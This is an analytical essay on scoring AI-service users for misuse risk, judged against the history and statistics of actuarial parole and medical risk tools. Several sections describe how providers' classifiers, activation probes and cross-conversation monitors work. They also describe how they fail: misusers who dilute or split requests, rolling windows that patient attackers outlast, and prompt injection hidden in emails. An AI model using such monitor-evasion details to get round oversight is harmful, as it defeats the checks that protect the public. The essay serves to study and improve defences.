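# User-level risk scoring for AI misuse, judged by research on actuarial risk tools

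## What user-level risk scoring and actuarial prediction are

User-level risk scoring assigns an account a number or category that indicates how likely its user is to be misusing a service. Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now assess accounts this way alongside an older safeguard, the message-level classifier, which is a model that judges a single request or response without considering the rest of the account's history. Both are meant to stop people from using AI for harms such as fraud, hacking and violence. A classifier leads the company to refuse a request, but a judgment about the account can lead it to restrict or ban the user or report them to the police. Criminologists have been building scores about people since the 1920s, at first for parole boards, and their record of successes and failures is useful for judging what the new scores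 can and cannot do.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot on Monday how home routers store their passwords. On Wednesday he asks for a script that lists every device on a network. On Friday he asks for a login script that waits between failed attempts so that the router doesn't lock it out. The following week he asks which internet addresses in his town belong to one provider. Each request is dual use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A message-level classifier might block only the Friday request. Stateful monitoring, which judges new activity in light of earlier activity, can assess all four requests as a group. Together they look like preparation for breaking into strangers' routers, but also like homework for a network security course.

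If the user is a student, he loses one answer when the company blocks the Friday request, but if the company decides he is a hacker, that affects how it treats him in every later conversation, including the one about his tax return.

Companies accept that risk because bad intentions often don't show in single messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says of violence that one message may look harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who sought help with hacking. The models refused their openly malicious requests, but these users mostly made "otherwise innocuous requests" and probably used the results elsewhere. Even an excellent message-level classifier would struggle to detect such misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) separates responses to single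 messages from responses to patterns. The company can steer or stop a reply when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware. It can also investigate patterns of violations and warn the user or close the account, and it uses summaries of many interactions to find conduct that breaks its rules "only in aggregate".

### What a flag can mean

An account is flagged when its score or activity crosses the threshold for review or action. A flag can be used to make three different claims: that the user broke a rule, intends harm now, or is likely to cause harm later.

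These claims need different evidence. To establish rule-breaking, a reviewer compares the log with the policy. To judge present intent, the reviewer has to infer a state of mind from words, and the router history shows how little a reviewer may be able to tell from them. A forecast of future harm is even harder to support, because nobody can check it on the day it is made. If a person with a 30 per cent risk never hurts anyone, that does not prove the figure wrong. One claim can also be true of a user when another is false. A security researcher who asks for working attack code without the required approval breaks a rule but means no harm. A swindler who asks for a polite business letter means harm but may break no rule that a reviewer could find in the log. Someone in a worsening crisis may intend no harm today and still be dangerous next month.

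Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, ask what it means for an algorithm to rate a defendant "high risk" if the label corresponds to, say, a 45 per cent chance of arrest within a year. The label might describe the defendant's character or their situation. The statistic is the same either way, but the right response depends on which it describes. For example, a starving person left alone with somebody else's sandwich is at high risk of stealing it, but the sensible response is to feed them.

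The Tumbler Ridge case shows why the distinction between evidence of present intent and a forecast matters. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account whose user later carried out a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policies and whether to refer the account to the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", so OpenAI did not alert the police. The company has since loosened its criteria for referral, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing target, means or timing, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account under the new protocol. The change moves the criteria partway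 from evidence of present intent towards a forecast. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the failure to alert the police, and Moon (2026) reported that the province sued the company over it in September 2026.

Providers often leave unclear in public statements which claim they are making. Under OpenAI's statement on community safety, reviewers determine whether flagged activity "violates our policies and/or indicates that a user may carry out" violence, which combines a finding about the past with a prediction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards around a model with strong hacking abilities, says the model refuses more often for "accounts assessed as higher risk". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "users flagged as potentially high risk". Neither phrase specifies whether these users have broken rules, seem to be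 attempting misuse, or only resemble others who were.

Anthropic's wording is firmer in *System Trust and Reporting*, which presents enforcement as a response to violations and reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. The grounds for bans include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, so the total is not a count of malicious users. Elsewhere Anthropic's wording mixes the categories again. Its trusted access programme for security work gives vetted users capabilities withheld from everyone else, and *Real-time cyber safeguards* bases one rule on intent, listing "any request with stated malicious intent" among the things forbidden at every level of access.

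"Risk" can also mean how dangerous a known offender is. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports that the company rated 56 per cent of the cases in the second half of the period as medium or high risk, up from 33 per cent in the first half, and gave one espionage campaign the maximum score of 100. These ratings cover only people the company had already caught, so they don't estimate the chance that an unexamined user is a misuser, which is the purpose of a user-level risk score.

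The ambiguity affects how a provider can justify its decisions. A provider that bans a user for breaking a rule can point to the message that broke it, but one that restricts a user for being high risk may have no such message and must then argue from how similar accounts have turned out. This kind of reasoning is called actuarial prediction, and it has a century of history.

### Actuarial prediction

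An actuarial tool is a fixed statistical rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a probability or risk category. The word comes from insurance. Schuessler (1955) explains in *Parole Prediction* that a life insurer tabulates deaths in a population to estimate the risk at each age, and that the parole actuary does the same with failures on parole.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess built the best-known early actuarial risk tool in 1928, for a commission reviewing parole in Illinois. He sorted the records of 3,000 parolees, drawn equally from three prisons, by 21 items such as type of offence, nationality and number of associates. Each man got one point for every item on which he belonged to a group that violated parole less often than average. Burgess then counted the violators at each level of points. In the table Schuessler reproduces, which covers 1,000 men, 1.5 per cent of those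 with 16 or more points violated parole, against 76 per cent of those with two to four. The largest group, 287 men with seven to nine points, had a rate of 44 per cent, which gives little guidance on whether any one of them would violate parole.

Illinois began using the method in 1933. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*, Burgess (1936) described it as a way of giving each man a "risk rating". He noted that if 30 per cent of an inmate's group violate parole, the rate doesn't show whether that inmate will, and he warned the parole board against using the figures too mechanically. Parole officers also received the figures, and their job was to prevent the predicted violations.

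The items have aged badly. One that Stevenson and Cox cite is a man's "social type", with values such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. They trace the early tools to a eugenic criminology that sorted people into reformable "normals" and born criminals. They also point out that nearly all of Burgess's facts dated from around the time of sentencing, so the score could hardly reflect whether a man had changed since. They rightly don't think this history discredits the tools in use today, but it shows how easily people turn a rate for a group into a belief about what somebody is.

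Other states were slow to follow. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *History of Risk Assessment* dates the wider spread of such tools in American criminal justice to the 1970s and 1980s, and the Prindle Institute's *An Algorithm Locked Me Up* counts four states using statistical models for parole in the 1980s and 26 by the 2000s. Clinicians meanwhile adopted similar instruments to predict violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review current tools including the LSI-R, common in sentencing and probation; COMPAS, which a private company sells to American courts; and the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up nine weighted factors to inform decisions about release before trial. Most of these instruments are simple sums, much like Burgess's. Lenders use scores of the same general kind to predict default, card companies to catch fraud, and security agencies to decide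 whom to search or investigate.

### Measuring how a score errs

Suppose a parole board scores 1,000 people, flags everyone above a threshold, and waits to see who violates parole. The numbers are invented, though the share of violators is close to the one in Burgess's table.

| | Violated parole | Did not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 560 | 650 |
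| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of scored people who actually belong to the target class, here 300 of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of that class that the board flags, 210 of 300, or 70 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags, 140 of 700, or 20 per cent. For AI accounts, misusers correspond to violators and innocent users to everyone else.

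A flagged person would most like to know how often a flag is right. The positive predictive value measures this as the share of flagged people who truly belong to the class, here 210 of 350, or 60 per cent. People often confuse it with the false positive rate, but in this table two flags in five are wrong even though the false positive rate is 20 per cent. The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. It falls as the class becomes rarer, and steeply once the class is very rare.

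Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor way to judge a tool. The board is right about 770 of 1,000 people, but it would have been right about 700 if it had flagged nobody. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a more extreme example in which fewer than 5 per cent of arrestees reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so the board catches more violators but also flags more innocent people. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put it, where to set the threshold is a normative matter and not an empirical one, because someone has to decide how many wrongful flags to accept for each violator caught.

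Researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve") to compare risk scores without fixing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violator has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violator, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The counts in Burgess's table give an AUC of about 0.79, which overstates the method's accuracy because he tested the points on the same men whose records he had used to set them.

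A score is calibrated if 30 per cent of the people given a 30 per cent risk turn out to belong to the class, and likewise for every other figure. A tool can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Schuessler describes a check of a 1938 Illinois table against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940. Their violation rates were consistently lower than the table predicted, by about 13 per cent on average, because conditions had changed since the table was made. Correct ranking is enough for a company that only wants to send its riskiest accounts to reviewers first, but a company that bans everyone above a stated probability needs that probability to be right.

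### How far the comparison carries

A parole board and an AI company face the same basic problem. Each uses recorded facts to score a person, and each is uncertain about the outcome it is trying to predict. Either can err by failing to prevent harm or by wrongly treating someone as dangerous. The same statistical measures apply in both cases.

The settings still differ a good deal. Parole violation is common, while people planning serious harm must be a tiny share of the hundreds of millions of users O'Leary describes. AI companies also have far richer data. A court tool uses a handful of facts such as age and criminal record, whereas an AI provider may hold months of a user's own words, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi expect machine learning to gain most over simple sums with this kind of material. Users can also adapt. A prisoner cannot change his record or take his case to a different parole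 board, but a chatbot user can rephrase, move to a competitor or open another account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second ChatGPT account that OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name. With AI accounts, a private company writes the rules, builds the score and hears the appeal. The sanctions are usually milder than detention. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for software developers, describes a temporary loss of access to certain models, with a seven-day period and a support address for those who can't wait, and says that legitimate security work may sometimes trigger it. Referral to the police is the exception, since a mistaken referral can harm a user about as much as a parole board's mistake can harm a prisoner.

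## How account activity is turned into a risk score

The best argument for scoring users is that some harmful projects contain no message worth blocking on its own. In 2025 OpenAI reported on people who applied for jobs under false identities and used AI at each step of recruitment. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as an example of what a message-level classifier misses. The impostors asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do. OpenAI could recognise the fraud only by looking at many requests together.

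Brown and colleagues define a decomposition attack as splitting a harmful task into parts that look innocent. They also cite the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hobby shooter might ask all three questions, so looking at them together would have proved nothing, but it might have given somebody a reason to investigate.

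A company that doesn't want to monitor accounts can make its classifier stricter for everyone instead. But to stop the hypothetical user who was working his way towards strangers' routers, it would also have to refuse the networking students. Scoring accounts lets the company limit those refusals to a few people. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses higher-risk accounts most of the dual-use security requests it would normally answer. Scoring can therefore spare innocent users as well as burden them, if it identifies the right accounts.

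Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a formula for its score, but their documents show the main stages. Classifiers assess the messages. The company adds facts about the account, uses some form of memory to carry the results from one conversation to the next, and flags accounts that cross a threshold.

### Judging the messages

OpenAI scans every conversation in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety classifies the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a similar cascade. Its first stage doesn't refuse exchanges but only passes them on for closer inspection, so it can be set to flag many of them. Together with other improvements, this cascade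 reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the researchers' earlier classifier.

Some of the fast classifiers are activation probes. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) it handles. Researchers can train a small classifier, the probe, to recognise harmful content from those numbers. Probes need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They also found that probes they had trained on short texts did badly on very long ones, a weakness that matters for heavy users. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use cascades that begin with a probe.

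A first stage that flags broadly does little harm if its flags only trigger a second check, but it could do more if each flag also counted towards the account's risk. A security teacher, for example, would repeatedly trigger the topical classifier, and the second tier would clear nearly all of those flags. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether cleared flags still count towards an account's risk.

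### Facts about the account

Card companies check a customer's payment method, device, location and identity for signs of fraud, and an AI company can hold the same kinds of information. Little is publicly known about how OpenAI and Anthropic weigh it. OpenAI writes that it uses "a variety of signals" to assess an account's potential for misuse, but doesn't list them. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in activity by comparing an account with typical patterns of use, and they check the company's own records against outside information about threats. Anthropic also has defences against fraudulent sign-ups, but doesn't describe them. Neither company explains whether a prepaid card or a login from another country raises a user's risk score.

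A user's identity and location affect what they can access. OpenAI lets individuals verify their identity to apply for its trusted access programme for security work, and it is tightening access in jurisdictions it considers high-risk.

These facts are a different sort of evidence from a message such as a request for malware, which is the user's own act. Thousands of strangers share a user's payment method, and if many of them turned out to be swindlers, the method will predict misuse. An honest customer who uses it will then start with a worse score before sending any messages.

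Metadata can also suggest that an account's owner is not responsible for misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports misuse that involved stolen credentials belonging to business customers. In such cases the owner is a victim, and a sudden change in how the account is used may be the only clue. A score based only on messages would wrongly count the misuse against the owner.

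Business accounts are also hard to score because one account may serve thousands of people. A company that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's models sends all its pupils' questions through a single account. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one pupil without cutting off the app. If the customer leaves the identifier out, the score reflects the combined activity of everyone who uses the app.

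### Remembering earlier conversations

In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a form of memory called safety summaries. These are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about an earlier conversation for ChatGPT to consider in a later one. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), they are used only for serious concerns about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time and may try similar methods for biology and hacking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a safeguard named "safety context" that combines safety signals across conversations. It appears to be the same system or a later version.

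OpenAI tested the summaries on deliberately hard cases. Safe responses across several conversations improved by 52 per cent where the danger was to other people and by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so if the 52 per cent is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20 per cent to 30 or from 60 to 91. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying, because an error in a summary carries over into the user's next conversation.

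A safety summary is prose, and OpenAI presents it as a way of shaping replies, so it isn't a user-level risk score in the strict sense. For hacking and biological weapons, though, OpenAI sends accounts that reach a defined level of risk to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human. Repeated attempts to chain software flaws into one attack can count against a user, as can a pattern of escalation towards harm. According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company also considers the severity of a violation and any earlier violations when it decides what to do.

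OpenAI has also widened the context that its monitoring systems examine for users it already considers high risk. This is a sensible way to use limited computing power, but it creates a feedback loop, because a monitor that examines more of an account's activity has more chances to find something suspicious, whoever owns the account.

Anthropic does some of its monitoring after the fact, using what it calls hierarchical summarisation. One step summarises each interaction, and the next examines the summaries for concerns about the account. The company uses this to watch for harmful hacking and for misuse of a feature that lets the model operate a computer. This takes far less computation than rereading everything, but the second step can't use anything the first leaves out. If a user asks for attack code and says it is for a class, but the summary omits the class, the second step can't count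 it in the user's favour.

Any such memory requires the company to store what people write, and many businesses had contracts under which it stored nothing. Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model, saying it could not detect misuse spread across sessions and accounts if it deleted each interaction. Banks, hospitals and law firms found this hard to accept. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that the company announced an alternative, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026.

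Under this scheme the business can keep the stored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic runs automated systems over a rolling window of the traffic, looking for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. Flags go straight to the business, whose staff decide what they mean, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. The company hasn't said how long the window is or how the systems combine signals within it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. The design suits them well because a bank's security team, for example, can ask whoever sent a strange request about it, which is a better check on a false flag than a reviewer at an AI company could make.

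OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing, which *Your data*, part of its developer documentation, now lists as an option. It also uses automated systems to look for patterns across related interactions without exposing the text to staff. But in the version OpenAI previewed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company itself receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide on enforcement. Its staff would then act on a rating without being able to read the messages behind it, unless the customer chose to share them.

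### Adding up the evidence

Probability theory gives a standard answer to how a company should combine many weak signals. For each message it estimates how likely a misuser would be to send it and how likely an innocent user would be, and divides the first by the second. A ratio above 1 counts against the user and a ratio below 1 counts in his favour. If the messages are independent, the company multiplies the ratios together. In practice people add their logarithms, which comes to the same thing:

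log odds after *n* messages = log odds at the start + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Here λᵢ is the log-likelihood ratio for message *i*, and the odds are the odds that the user is a misuser.

Suppose that each of the four requests about routers is three times as likely to come from an intruder as from an innocent user. One such request triples the odds that the user is an intruder, and all four multiply them by 3⁴, or 81. If one user in 10,000 is planning a break-in, the four requests raise the probability for this user from 0.01 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. Together they are much stronger evidence than any single request, but the user is still almost certainly innocent.

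If he now sends 16 more requests of the same kind, the sum greatly overstates the risk. Twenty factors of three multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion, which is effectively certainty. But a student with a long assignment would keep sending such requests once he had started, so the later ones are nearly as likely from a student as from an intruder and should add almost nothing to the sum. The correct ratio for each message compares how likely it is from an intruder and from a student, given all the earlier messages. A sum that ignores the earlier messages counts the same evidence repeatedly.

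A simple model shows the size of the error. It assumes that each message has a numerical score that follows a bell curve, with the same spread but a different average for innocent users and misusers, and that any two scores from one user have correlation *r*. The correct total is then the simple sum divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. With 20 requests and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, and requests that seemed to multiply the odds by 3.5 billion actually multiply them by about 27. The factor never passes 39, however many more of these requests the student sends.

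Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how it combines signals, so outsiders can't tell whether their systems overcount in this way. Giving an account's whole history to a language model avoids explicitly adding up signals, but the model may still count ten versions of one question as ten reasons for suspicion. That mistake is harder to spot because there is no formula to check.

### Thresholds and heavy users

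The crudest rule does no adding at all. The company flags an account as soon as any one of its messages sets off the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *a* of innocent messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that an innocent user has at least one false flag after *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent messages, the chance that an innocent user is flagged at least once is 1 per cent after 10 messages, 10 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. Most innocent people who use the service heavily therefore end up with a flag. To hold the chance at 1 per cent for somebody who sends 1,000 messages, the company would need a classifier that wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000.

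In practice, false flags cluster on particular users. A classifier that wrongly flags one of a penetration tester's requests will probably wrongly flag the next, since she does much the same work every day. Because more of the errors fall on the same people, fewer innocent users get any flags, but those who do get more of them and come to look like persistent offenders.

A company can wait until a user has several flags before marking them as risky. If it requires three, and the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly marking an innocent user with 1,000 messages falls from 63 per cent to 8 per cent. At 3,000 messages the chance is back up to 58 per cent, so requiring more flags only delays the problem. Dividing the flags by the number of messages removes the penalty for heavy use, but it lets a misuser hide a few harmful requests among many harmless ones. A rolling window limits how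 much history can count against anyone, but a patient misuser can wait until earlier steps fall outside it.

Dai and Dong (2026) publish a complete suspicion score in *Let Them Steal*, so readers can see how heavy use affects it. They want to catch people who copy a commercial model by asking it a great many questions and training their own model on the answers. Every query starts at 0.20. A length of eight tokens or more adds 0.15, words such as "define" and "explain" add at most 0.15, and a final term rises with the number of queries in the session, to a maximum of 0.35. The defence starts when the score exceeds 0.6.

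The wording of a query can therefore raise the score to 0.50 at most, and the rest has to come from sustained use. If the designer has set the formula for an attacker who can make 1,000 queries, a medical student who keeps asking for explanations crosses the threshold after roughly 140 questions. The last term makes sense for Dai and Dong's purpose, because copying a model takes many queries and their defence only adds a pointer to a useless topic at the end of each answer. In a score for hacking or violence that can lead to a ban, the same term would mostly measure how heavily people use the model.

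OpenAI's emphasis on repeated attempts suggests that it doesn't usually act against an account over a single flag. OpenAI writes that its thresholds and practices vary by product and will keep changing. It doesn't publish the thresholds, and it keeps some details of its safeguards private because attackers could use them. That is a fair reason for withholding the exact thresholds, but not for withholding the share of innocent users who cross them.

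### What the published tests count

Three studies give figures for monitors of this kind, and each of them counts something different.

Brown and colleagues count users, but the users are simulated. The researchers had a model break two sets of questions into innocent-looking parts. Leading models almost never refuse the questions in one set and consistently refuse those in the other. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, could barely distinguish parts of harmful questions from parts of harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.60. Training it on examples of this attack raised the AUC to 0.76. The researchers then assembled users with between 10 and 400 prompts each. For each user, they had a model judge, as a group, the 30 prompts that the trained classifier scored as most suspicious.

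This buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B, which was better able to connect the prompts to one another. The buffer also outperformed a rolling window of recent prompts, where an attacker can push out earlier prompts by asking harmless questions. But the false positive rate still rose considerably when attackers diluted their requests.

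The buffer is also biased against heavy users. An innocent person's 30 most suspicious prompts out of 400 will look worse than another's 30 out of 40 because there were more to choose from, and the 370 harmless prompts don't count in his favour. Drawing prompts at random also ignores the fact that a real user's job or hobby shapes everything he asks, which makes him harder to judge.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, tested 17 monitor configurations on them, and counted the results by transcript. The monitors rated suspicion throughout each transcript, and the researchers set the thresholds so that at most 10 per cent of benign transcripts were flagged. Some of the harmful users had split their projects into innocent steps. A monitor that rated only the agent's latest action caught 78 per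 cent of these projects, while one that rated the same action in the context of everything before it caught 94 per cent. This is the best evidence in the three studies that monitoring with more of the history finds misuse that a message-level classifier misses.

But the flags often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues marked the part of each transcript between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. Even the best monitor raised its first flag within that part for only about half of the split-up projects. The other monitors mostly flagged too soon, often at preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. A company that wants to prevent harm may welcome an early flag, but it is then acting on a forecast rather than a violation.

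Two other results affect whether a flagged transcript should count against the user. In some transcripts, the harmful instruction came from an outsider who had hidden it in something the agent read, such as an email. Monitors that judged the agent's actions in context caught nearly all of these attacks. The user had done nothing wrong, so a company that counted every harmful transcript against the account would be punishing the target of the attack. In other transcripts, the agent refused a harmful request as soon as it came up, but on most of the underlying models the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these transcripts. Pramod and colleagues treat those flags as errors because no harm followed, but they are not clearly errors in a score about the user, who did make the request. All the transcripts are synthetic, and a single model wrote the agents' replies and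 simulated the tools.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, describes a probe that follows a conversation token by token and keeps a running memory of what came earlier. The researchers measured its performance on chunks and traces. A chunk is one request, action or explanation, and a trace is the whole recorded conversation, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. The probe caught 93.1 per cent of the harmful chunks in the test, compared with 72.7 per cent for a large general-purpose model that read the text. The researchers had set the threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of benign traces in a separate sample, and in the test the probe flagged 5.44 per cent.

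The 93 per cent and 5 per cent rates cannot be read as the shares of misusers the probe catches and other users it flags. A misuser whose conversation contains ten harmful chunks gives the probe ten chances to detect misuse, so the share of misusers it catches could well be higher than 93 per cent. An innocent user has many conversations, so if each carries a 5 per cent risk of a false flag, the risk over a month is higher. The benign traces in the test were also deliberately difficult. With the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues found that the probe flagged only 0.56 per cent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. On single requests, it caught 78.7 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.73 per cent of harmless questions about security, about ten times the rate for entire coding sessions.

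The table shows the chance that an innocent user has at least one false flag at each of these rates, assuming errors are independent and any flag counts.

| Study | What the rate counts | False positive rate | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 5% | 43% |
| Alfano and colleagues | Difficult benign traces | 5.44% | 43% | over 99% |
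| Alfano and colleagues | Harmless security questions | 5.73% | 45% | over 99% |
| Pramod and colleagues | Benign transcripts | 10% (the limit set) | 65% | over 99% |

The researchers chose thresholds that make monitors easy to compare. They don't suggest banning everyone who draws a single flag, and no provider would. To score users, a provider needs to know what share of real innocent accounts its whole system flags in a month, with heavy users shown separately, and none of the three papers measured this.

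## What the score is taught to predict

An AI company has no list of which users are misusers, unlike researchers who test monitors on simulated users they created themselves. When a swindler asks a chatbot for a polite business letter, he sends it from his own email account. His victim complains to a bank or the police, who rarely have reason to ask what software wrote it, so the AI company almost never finds out whether anyone lost money.

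The company therefore has to train and check its score on proxy labels, which are recorded outcomes that stand in for the one it can't observe. OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about the labels they use, but three kinds are easy to obtain. A human reviewer or a model can judge whether a conversation breaks the usage policy. The company can treat accounts it has already banned as examples of misusers. It can also use red-team traffic, which comes from people it pays to attack its systems.

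Policy judgements, bans and red-team exercises don't record whether harm occurred. A policy judgement is made by somebody who sees the conversation but not what the user did next. Bans record the company's past decisions, some of which didn't concern harmful use. Red-teamers imitate criminals but lose nothing if the company notices them, so they probably try things that a careful criminal wouldn't.

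A score trained on bans predicts bans. If the company bans an account whenever a review finds a violation, then for an account with recorded features *x*,

P(ban | *x*) = P(review | *x*) × P(review finds a violation | review, *x*)

Suppose that 1 per cent of users who do security work are misusers, as are 1 per cent of other users, and that reviews are always right. If the company reviews 50 per cent of the security accounts and 5 per cent of the others, it bans 0.5 per cent of the first group and 0.05 per cent of the second. A score trained on those bans will rate security work as ten times riskier.

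### Arrests and medical bills

Criminologists have this problem because they want to predict crime but mostly have records of arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can improve its predictions of arrest while worsening its predictions of crime. In its example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. But he is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests gives him the higher score once it includes neighbourhood.

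The general rule is to leave out a fact if, among people whose records are otherwise the same, it is associated with a higher rate of the label but a lower rate of the real outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by random error, more information still helps. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied their argument to 25,918 felony arrests, but they had to simulate the crimes because nobody had recorded them. Their results therefore show how the error arises, but not how often.

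For AI accounts, the amount of monitoring can have the same effect as the neighbourhood. Suppose two accounts have three recorded violations each, but the company has read everything the first user wrote and only a sample of the second user's messages. The second user has probably committed more violations. A model trained on recorded violations would still predict more for the first user if its inputs showed which account the company monitored more closely.

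Medical researchers have been able to measure the damage from predicting a proxy better, because they could check the proxy against the real outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict what each patient would cost. This seemed reasonable, since sicker people usually cost more and insurers record every bill.

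At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The tool didn't use race as an input. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care, so the tool rated them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

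An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this, because the tool was well calibrated for the outcome its developer had chosen, which was cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different labels. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7 per cent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

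An AI company could make the same mistake without noticing. If it later bans 30 per cent of the accounts it scored at 30 per cent risk, its score is perfectly calibrated for bans, but the company still doesn't know how many of those users meant harm. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because hospitals had blood tests and diagnoses to compare with the bills, whereas most kinds of AI misuse have no comparable second record.

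### Outcomes that a ban hides

Even a court that picks a sensible outcome to predict can't observe it for everyone. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him. Judges choose whom to release, sometimes for reasons that aren't recorded, so the released defendants aren't a random sample. A tool that looks accurate for them may do badly on the defendants who were detained.

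The paper's partial remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose that judges receive similar mixes of cases, and that a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 while a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the tool pick the ten riskiest to detain. They then compare the failures among the remaining 80 with the failures among the strict judge's 80. This tests the tool fairly without guessing what defendants whom no judge released would have done.

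Bans create the same gap, since a company can't see what a user would have done with an account it has closed. The company is also worse off than the court in two ways. A court eventually learns whether a released defendant turns up, but a company that leaves an account open may never learn of the harm its user causes. And a company that uses bans as labels records every banned user as a misuser, which is like a court recording every detained defendant as having skipped his trial.

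Contraction could still be of some use. If a company assigned flagged accounts to reviewers at random, it could follow the accounts that lenient reviewers left open and count how many later committed a clear violation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) instead fills in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This makes sense when the agreement comes from expertise, as it might if every reviewer bans users who ask for help extorting a hospital, but it is dangerous when reviewers agree because they all follow the same bad guideline. Statisticians are still working on the problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes new methods and tests of them in criminal justice.

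### How scrutiny can confirm itself

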